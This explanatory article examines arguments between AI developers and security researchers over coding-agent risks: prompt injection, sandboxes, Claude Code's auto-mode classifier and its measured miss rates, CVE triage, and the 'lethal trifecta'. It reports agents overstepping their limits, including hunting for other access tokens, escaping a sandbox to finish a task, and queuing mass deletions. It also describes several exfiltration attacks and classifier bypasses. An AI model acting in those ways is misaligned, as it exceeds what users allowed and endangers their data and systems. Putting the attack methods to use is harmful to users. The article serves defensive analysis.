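# Disputes between developers and security researchers over the worst that AI agents can do

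## What an agent can do, and how claims about its risks reach the public

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Programming agents came into wide use in 2025, and a public argument about their dangers developed at the same time. The argument is mainly between practitioners, who build with agents or use them for daily work, and security researchers, who look for and report ways a system can fail or an attacker can break it. The two groups often disagree about the worst case, meaning the most harmful outcome a speaker thinks possible for a given agent in a given setting.

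In 2025 and 2026, people argued over how closely users should supervise Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, over the design of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to outside tools), over reported flaws in Microsoft Copilot and the open-source agent OpenClaw, and over agents that deleted data without any attacker being involved. One small task can illustrate most of the terms they used.

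### One task, step by step

A developer might ask a coding agent to read a weather service's documentation page, write a script that downloads tomorrow's forecast, and run it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the loop such a product follows, in which the model gathers context, acts through tools, checks the result and repeats, sometimes for dozens of actions.

The agent starts by fetching the page. A stranger wrote the page, so its text is untrusted, and that text enters the model's input alongside the developer's request. Microsoft, in an account of how it defends its own products, explains that the model can wrongly treat part of the outside text as an instruction. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker can hide the instructions from human readers by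 using white text on a white background. Emails and shared documents can also carry them.

Writing the script is the least risky part. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can usually undo the changes.

Running the script is different because it gives the agent access to credentials and the network at the same time. Unless restricted, Claude Code can run any terminal command its user could. Developers' machines commonly hold access keys for cloud services and code repositories, and a program that the agent starts can read them. The script also needs network access to fetch a forecast from the weather service, and the same access can be used to send a key out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for the rival agent Codex, describes a similar case in which a bug report asks the agent to run a short command that supposedly reproduces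 a fault. The command sends the developer's last commit message to the attacker's server.

Two kinds of control limit what an agent can do. An approval prompt asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Under Codex's default settings, the weather script could write inside the project folder but could not reach the network until the developer agreed. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network requests, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier decides instead of the user.

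An approval prompt only helps if the developer checks what they are approving. The file name in a request to run "forecast.py" doesn't show what the script does, so the developer would have to open it. A sandbox does not depend on anyone's attention, but it has to restrict both network and file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any keys it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

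Even a sound sandbox can leak data through the connections it has to allow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an outside report about Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product cannot function without them. The report showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic has since changed the filter so that it accepts only the session's own credential.

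The blast radius is everything an agent could damage if it went wrong. For the weather task on an unprotected laptop, that means the project, every account whose keys are stored on the disk, and whatever those accounts control. In a sandbox where the agent can reach only the project folder and the weather service, the blast radius is the folder, plus anything a person could smuggle out through the service. Some of the damage would be permanent, because Claude Code saves copies of files but not of remote databases or live deployments. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the potential damage keeps growing with every new permission.

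A threat model specifies what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, and under which assumptions. One for the weather task might be to protect the developer's cloud keys from the author of the web page, assuming that the developer is honest and the operating system works. If the threat is instead the agent's own mistakes, the worst case is different, even on the same laptop. Anthropic's threat model for code that claude.ai runs on the company's servers is meant to protect the company's infrastructure, and its customers from one another, not the user's machine.

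A security boundary is a line that a system promises to enforce, so any crossing of it counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft publishes a list of the boundaries it will defend in Windows. The list includes the separation between two users' data but expressly excludes the separation between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system. By default, nothing counts as a boundary unless Microsoft has named it. Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says he would rather have companies commit to the lines they draw and publicly abandon the bad ones. In the weather task, the sandbox wall could be a security boundary if the vendor says so, but the model's tendency to ignore hidden instructions could hardly be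 one, because Anthropic concedes that protection inside the model will never be completely effective.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sorts dangerous actions by four causes. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one incident the company logged, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. The second is an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, as when an agent wipes a shared database that it assumed was a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as a hidden line on a weather page, contains instructions meant to redirect it. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its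 own. A hypothetical example is an agent that stores a copy of cloud keys for later use without being told to. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see this cause in practice.

These categories overlap. One user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, which could count as overeagerness or as a mistake. Anthropic's May article reports that Claude models escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It classifies this as model misbehaviour, a category broad enough to include both overeagerness and misalignment.

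The May article adds the user as a source of danger, which the March list leaves out. In a company exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee by email into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing the agent read looked suspicious, because the instructions came from its own user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, which is plausible, but the exercise did not test it.

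The cause of an agent's action affects what counts as evidence about it. Overeager help and honest mistakes need no attacker, so ordinary use produces examples, and practitioners can judge from experience how often they occur. Prompt injection requires an attacker. A proof of concept, which is a demonstration that an attack works under stated conditions, establishes that an agent can fall for the attack, but not how many people will try it.

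### From private report to public score

If a researcher finds that the weather page can make the agent read files outside its sandbox, the custom is to report it privately first. In *How we approach security*, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw to keep it private, report it through HackerOne (a platform that handles such reports for vendors) with steps to reproduce it, and allow time for a fix.

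Staff at the vendor then triage the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability and how urgent it is. For Windows, Microsoft considers whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If it meets both criteria, Microsoft normally releases a security update; otherwise, by default, it only considers the matter for a later version. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability if the injected instruction leaks data or triggers actions the user did not intend, but not if it only changes the model's answer.

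Some vulnerability reports lead to fixes. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders sent Anthropic three reports of ways to exploit the same weakness in Claude Code, which processed material from a freshly downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, an attacker's command could run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask before processing the material. Vendors and projects mark other reports "out of scope", meaning they will not treat them as vulnerabilities. The people who submitted those reports can drop the matter, contest the decision or publish their findings.

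An accepted flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also as conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, developers and researchers can disagree about what it covers and whether it was violated.

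Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and the one with the closest claim to the product has the right of first refusal. That authority is often the vendor, which may therefore both judge the report and decide first whether the flaw gets an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. If the flaw is still private and the authority finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure.

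Under the rules, authorities should not ordinarily count it as a vulnerability when someone evades a detection method that is imperfect by nature. A classifier that screens an agent's actions seems to be such a method, since it lets through some share of dangerous actions. Bypassing it once will therefore probably not earn an identifier, while escaping a sandbox may. Authorities may also decline to count default settings that are widely known and consistently well documented, but should count defaults that behave in surprising or poorly documented ways. A vendor that has described a danger in its manual is thus better placed to reject a report about it. However, an authority must not refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI. If it cannot reach a clear decision, it should lean towards assigning one, so an identifier can mark an issue that people merely need to discuss.

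Many CVE records also carry a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, hardware and software vendors first developed the system to meet demand for a uniform way to rate severity. Scores run from 0 to 10. In recent versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical".

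A CVSS base score rates the innate characteristics of a flaw, though newspaper readers could easily take a 9.8 to mean that disaster is nearly certain. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database supplies only the base score. Users must fill in other groups of metrics themselves to account for whether attackers are currently using the flaw and what a particular organisation would lose. A flaw in the weather agent would have the same base score on a laptop full of company keys as on an empty test machine. The database also assumes the worst where details are missing and gives a published vulnerability with no details a 10.0, so a very high score can result from a vendor disclosing little.

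Publication comes last, ideally on a date that the finder and vendor have agreed. The numbering authority must publish its record within 72 hours of disclosing the identifier. Sometimes the finder publishes before the problem is fixed. The security researcher Johann Rehberger did so on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, which criticises a ready-made list of websites that Codex users can let their agent contact. OpenAI had invited feedback on the list but, at the time of the post, had not acted on suggestions to tighten it.

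### Who is speaking, and what they stand to gain

Practitioners want agents to save them time, and each interruption reduces the savings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The keenest users may already have been more productive, so the setting may account for less of the increase. Practitioners also bear much of the loss when something breaks, and Anthropic's documentation makes them responsible for checking commands before approving them.

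Independent researchers depend on their findings for credit and, from some vendors, bounties. Microsoft, for example, names Rehberger as the person who reported a way of leaking data from an AI product through images, which the company then blocked. Severe findings attract more notice than mild ones, which gives researchers a reason to describe the worst case vividly. But exaggerating is risky, because vendors and other researchers can try to reproduce the attack.

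Security firms that sell products have a more obvious interest. Adversa AI's *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks* places Codex in a category called "Exposed Giants", and Adversa sells security for AI systems, so an alarming rating also advertises its services. The rating could still be accurate, and the report credits Codex's network-off default with limiting the possible damage. Other firms are paid by the developers whose products they test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, worked with Apollo Research on further attacks, and published favourable results from both in the post announcing the new default.

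Vendors make money when people adopt their agents, and Anthropic openly argues that more is lost by not deploying agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. It also kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because it judged that the model could do too much damage. A vendor that accepts a security report has to spend engineering time on it and perhaps pay a bounty, and can also commit itself to maintaining a security boundary it never meant to promise. If it rejects a report and the flaw later leads to a real breach, the harm to the vendor is far greater.

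The volunteers who maintain open-source software handle the same reports unpaid, and a weak report takes as much of their time as a good one. Some communities have organised their own triage. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, written for projects around the Erlang programming language, notes that the CVE Program deliberately leaves many edge cases to judgement. The foundation uses a definition limited to weaknesses in "computational logic", which is narrower than the wording now in the program's rules. A complaint that an agent obeys text from strangers fits the program's broader wording better.

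These roles overlap. Simon Willison is a developer who works with agents every day, and he also coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's May article from a customer's point of view. He complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard for him to know how far to trust them.

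## Claude Code's approval prompts and the move to automatic approval

Claude Code originally required the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could turn off the approval prompts by starting the program with the --dangerously-skip-permissions option. Since August 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have opened in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to approve each action. Both the option and auto mode set off arguments about how much harm an agent could do with nobody watching, and auto mode came with a good deal of data.

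### Running without prompts

The option puts Claude Code into what Anthropic's documentation calls bypassPermissions mode, in which commands and edits run as soon as the agent issues them. A few checks remain, such as a prompt before Claude Code deletes the user's home directory or the root of the disk, but a user can remove that one with a second switch named CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic warns that the mode offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and tells people to use it only in isolated environments without internet access, such as a container or a virtual machine. In a dialog shown only the first time someone uses the mode, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked.

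Even so, Anthropic found in mid-2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. That figure includes both users who first confine the agent to a container, as the documentation advises, and users who run it directly on their everyday laptops.

Some people who follow AI safety closely also let their agents run unrestricted, and by January 2026 they were having to defend the habit. One defence was that no catastrophe had happened even though many people were using coding agents. The reply was that this was true, but models were improving every couple of months while users' habits stayed the same, so someone who had accepted the risk with one model would keep taking it with a stronger one without ever deciding to.

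Other users said that the benefits outweighed the risks. The critics objected that users see the benefits every day but don't see the risks until something breaks, so the benefits always seem greater. This is a reason to distrust a quick comparison, but a careful one might still reach the same conclusion.

The most sweeping defence of unrestricted agents was that only superintelligence matters. If the main danger is a sudden leap to an AI far beyond human ability, the permissions on one person's laptop do not affect it. People seldom state the view this bluntly. Others replied that an unrestricted agent can already run malicious code or leak private data, and that these problems are worth avoiding whatever comes later.

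The worst case under discussion was that a user's machine would be ruined and strangers would get everything stored on it, which is modest by the standards of AI safety. The critics wanted each user to state explicitly which risks they accepted. This is useful because the user can check their set-up against the statement. For example, someone who writes "I can accept losing this project folder, but not the keys to my employer's cloud account" may notice that the keys are on the same disk as the folder.

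Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, argues in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that the people to worry about are those who keep the prompts on. In his example, Claude Code prompts the user to approve writing a script, then running it. The script has a bug, so more prompts follow to edit it and run it again. Each request looks fine, and after a handful of them the user approves new ones because the earlier ones were fine. Fisher says the user has by then in effect turned the prompts off, but still has to sit at the keyboard to approve each request.

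Companies give a new employee accounts, and the services behind those accounts refuse any request the employee isn't authorized to make. Nobody reads the employee's scripts before they run. Fisher would treat agents the same way, and compares two imaginary colleagues. Bob approves every action himself because his machine holds credentials he wouldn't trust Claude with. Alice skips the prompts, so she has had to give her agent credentials it can safely hold. Fisher expects Bob to be the one who causes a production incident, because his safety depends on never approving a harmful action by mistake.

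That last step is the weak one, because skipping the prompts gives Alice a reason to narrow her credentials but doesn't make her do it. She might skip the prompts on a laptop like Bob's. Narrow credentials also do little to protect data that the agent needs for its work. An agent that may read a company's source code can leak it, and the service that holds the code will record only legitimate access. If Alice does narrow her credentials, though, Fisher's advice is close to that of the flag's critics, who recommend limiting the possible damage first and then letting the agent run freely within those limits.

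### How often people refuse

Anthropic calls the problem that Fisher describes approval fatigue. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would accept those too. As supporting evidence of fatigue, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. The practitioner Jeroen Vonk (2026) says in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that this contrast is what makes the 97% meaningful. But a user can reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, so there would be some gap between the two rates even if everyone read every command.

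As of June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule in their settings files that let certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These users had chosen settings that meant they were not asked for approval very often.

Some practitioners keep the prompts so they can follow what the agent is doing to their code and why, rather than to guard against danger. A classifier that approves steps for them can't provide that understanding, however accurate it is. They accept that they are slower than people who let the agent run.

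### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the feature as a middle path, with fewer interruptions than manual approval and less risk than skipping every check. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6* that this was "very obviously The Way", provided Anthropic did it properly.

In the weather task from the previous section, the agent fetches the documentation page. A separate program scans the text for signs of hidden instructions before the model receives it. If the program finds any, it adds a warning and passes the page on. The agent can then write its script inside the project folder without a check, but it needs the classifier's approval to run it.

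The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags an action, and it reasons at length before making the final decision. Both stages are supposed to judge what a command would do, so a harmful command should not get through just because the agent has put the harmful code in a file with an innocent name, such as "forecast.py".

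Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests themselves), but deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results that tools return. A misguided agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. If the agent wants to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. OpenAI's checker for Codex also reads shortened tool outputs and can run its own read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

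The hardest thing to judge is whether the user has consented to an action. Anthropic treats anything the agent chooses on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. According to its current documentation, telling Claude "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) does not authorise any force-push, because the user has not named the branch. "Don't push" blocks every push until the user lifts the ban, but the ban can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs certainty. The default list of forbidden actions also includes starting another agent with --dangerously-skip-permissions outside a sandbox.

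When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### The March miss rates

In March, Anthropic published three measurements of its automatic approval system. The system blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Anthropic called the 17% figure "the honest number".

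The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, about twenty times as many as the full system. Anthropic chose the full system, which interrupts users less but misses more overeager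 actions.

Outside researchers have focused on the same weak point. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their benchmark has 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and specifies exactly which targets the agent may touch.

Anthropic said that a 17% miss rate was a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping every check, but that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved each action by hand. The company recommended the mode to people who already skipped checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It said that auto mode could not simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

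### Testers against the classifier

By August, Anthropic was instead comparing auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer. Anthropic also checked how auto mode would have ruled on the same commands.

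The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two objected, which is enough to reconstruct the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. A second check by people this inattentive would hardly have improved on the classifier. The result is so one-sided that small flaws in the study could not reverse it.

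It is less clear that fatigue explains why testers missed dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, so their attention apparently declined. But five in six missed the command even at the start, before they had much time to tire. They were working on someone else's code, with nothing of their own to lose. Developers on their own machines might do better, though how much better is unknown. The study also doesn't show how a careful reviewer would have done, which is the comparison that mattered in March.

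Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

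These users had real projects at stake, which answers one objection to the tester study. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim but doesn't settle it, because the users chose their own settings, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is more delicate. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode users more readily for minor matters, serious cases make up a smaller share of those sessions without being any rarer.

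The company also described three actions that auto mode had stopped within the company. In one, without any attacker involved, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The other two were a plan to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed, and a request for full administrative control when the task needed only read access to billing.

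Another piece of evidence in the same article is weaker. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, and Anthropic took this as proof that the classifier was useful. But at the March false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so Gusto's figure could consist largely of false alarms.

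### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic had outside firms test auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

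The held-out attacks matter most, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. If their miss rate also started at 12%, halving it and adding the new misses gives nearly 8%. So the improvement seems real, but a determined tester still got some attacks through. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that 7% is not the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

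Trajectory Labs ran the test that attracted the most attention. It ran ten attempts at each of 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful, such as sending out private data. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with an automatic reviewer switched on. OpenAI had released a new version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results, so its rate may have changed.

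The zero mostly reflects the models' own resistance to the attacks, rather than the effect of auto mode. With all permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to none could easily be luck. Such a low rate is good for users, but it leaves very few successful attacks on which to test the classifier. Codex is a more informative case, because its automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

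### What zero successes can show

A test with no failures doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that the result leaves reasonably open, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance falls to 5%:

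(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 720 independent attempts, it gives an upper bound of about 0.4%, so the test is consistent with attacks succeeding as often as one time in 250.

But the 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and a model that ignores a hidden instruction once will probably ignore it the next nine times. If all ten runs of a scenario always turned out alike, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 4%. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between that and the figure for 720 independent attempts. Testing three models adds little, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

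Both bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers can change a failed attempt and try again, and once they find a method that works, they will use it every time. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the test measured how well those attacks carried over to newer models. However many times it was repeated, it could not measure what someone could achieve by optimising attacks against Opus 5 itself.

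An open contest earlier in the summer had the same limitation. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant built on OpenClaw and try to extract its secrets. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded, even though participants could adapt their attacks in a way that a fixed set of scenarios cannot. Willison took the result as a sign that the AI labs' training was making attacks much harder. He still would not deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attempt would fail.

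Willison reacted to auto mode in much the same way. He accepted that confirmation fatigue was real and that auto mode was a better solution than constantly asking people to click "OK", but pointed out that the classifier had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Prompt injection worried him more than accidents, and he wanted independent confirmation on that point, though he said he would be glad to see his prediction of a disaster proved wrong. He imagined a case that no version of auto mode seemed able to handle, in which a software package's ordinary setup instructions call for a second package that turns out to be malicious.

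### The Rehberger report

On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks after the new default took effect, Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode. According to Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack succeeded in three of five runs for one version, three of five for a second and four of five for a third. Three successes in five runs fit any true rate from about 15% to about 95%, so the percentages are very imprecise, but even one success shows that the rate for this attack isn't zero. Crosley notes that this doesn't contradict the advertised zero, because the 72 scenarios did not include Rehberger's method.

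Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", meaning that it did not consider the issue a vulnerability to fix. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the rest of its answer was that auto mode exists for convenience and that its classifier makes a best effort but is "not a security guarantee". Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site, but it says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The answer Rehberger described also fits the CVE Program's rule that getting past an inherently imperfect detector is not ordinarily a vulnerability.

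Anthropic's staff had sounded more confident elsewhere. Before the August figures came out, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison in a public conversation that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After publication, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that they should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Rehberger found it hard to reconcile the advertised zero with the dismissal of the report. His complaint is fair when applied to the publicity, because a developer who heard only those remarks would reasonably have expected more than a best-effort classifier. The August article itself, however, says that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

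Willison first discussed the report as a break in Claude Code's protection against prompt injection. On Lobsters, a forum for programmers, the commenter hyperpape objected that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) conceded the point four days after the attack became public and called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

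If hyperpape is right, the report doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, because that result concerns prompt injection. But the report does show that the test covers only part of what people care about. A developer who wants to protect cloud keys from whoever wrote a web page could lose them whether the agent obeys a hidden instruction or fails in some other way.

Commenters on Hacker News, another forum, disagreed about whether auto mode was to blame. In a thread Recursing opened, titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, yeputons argued that the attack would work just as well under manual approval. That is plausible, given how few testers refused even clearly dangerous commands. Kevsim answered that auto mode gives people a false sense of security and leads them to think they don't need a proper sandbox, where the same attack would be comparatively harmless. Someone could check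 this by counting how many users run a sandbox before and after switching to auto mode, but neither commenter offered such figures.

### Safer than the average user, without a guarantee

Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than the average user concerns how often things go wrong. A guarantee would have to cover every case, including those an attacker chooses. Suppose a developer's agent attempts ten clearly dangerous commands in a year, the August study's rates apply, and each decision is independent. If the developer responded to prompts like the average tester, between eight and nine of the commands would run on average, compared with about one under auto mode. That is a large improvement, but auto mode would still have a 69% chance of letting at least one through, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the command can reach.

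The two sides largely accepted the same figures but drew different conclusions from them. Anthropic concluded that an automatic check, though fallible, is a better default than a person who approves nearly everything, because it isn't subject to fatigue. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Rehberger concluded that anyone leaving an agent unattended should put it in a container or virtual machine, restrict its network access and keep credentials away from it. Willison agreed with him for cases where an agent might attract an attacker's attention. Anthropic doesn't dispute this advice, and by Rehberger's account it also regards operating-system isolation and network controls as the real boundary.

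Who benefits from the default is still disputed. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who were already skipping checks, and the evidence for it is strong in their case. The default also reaches people who used to read each command carefully, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with them. Vonk raises a related concern about people who have never thought about whether to use auto mode. He adopted it in June, knowing what it did and accepting the consequences if it went wrong. Someone who just installs the program has made no such decision, although Anthropic shows a notice the first time a session opens in auto mode by default.

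Anthropic has since extended the new default to terminal sessions on every plan, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start sessions in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode.

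## The "lethal trifecta" warning and the disaster that had not come

Willison's doubts about auto mode rest on an argument he published in June 2025 that gave developers a simple test for a dangerous set-up. He also predicted about every six months that a prompt injection attack would soon do enough damage to make headlines. By December 2026 he was still waiting for such an attack, and people disagreed about what its absence meant.

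### Three capabilities that together allow theft

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily trick an agent into handing over private data if the agent has three capabilities: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

The argument starts with prompt injection. A model can't reliably tell a stranger's text from its user's request, so whoever wrote a web page can sometimes give the agent instructions. If the agent also has access to private data and a way to send it out, the attacker can use those instructions to steal the data. Removing the untrusted text, the private data or the way out prevents the theft. The weather task from the first section, run on an unprotected laptop, has all three.

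An agent can send data out in ways that are easy to overlook. Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click, because a web address can carry data. In July 2026, he described how Ayush Paul got around a protection in Anthropic's Claude chat. Claude was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, so that a hostile page couldn't get it to visit an address containing the user's secrets. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

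The June post lists fourteen earlier products in which Willison had seen this kind of attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok, and three more from the preceding weeks. Vendors had fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route attackers could use to send data out. But a vendor can do that only for its own product, and a user who connects one vendor's email tool to another's file tool can create the trifecta without anyone having checked the combination.

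Willison dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker who fails can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, fourteen attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of success. Web developers can demand more because programs can reliably prevent SQL injection, the older database attack after which Willison named prompt injection, by sending commands and untrusted text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equally reliable separation for language models. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security writer Bruce Schneier as saying that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

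The case against a filter that stops 95% of attacks is strongest when an attacker has chosen a specific target. An attacker who instead plants one web page and waits for passing agents may get only one attempt at each. If the attacker hasn't designed the page to get past the filter, the filter protects 95% of the people who would otherwise have lost data.

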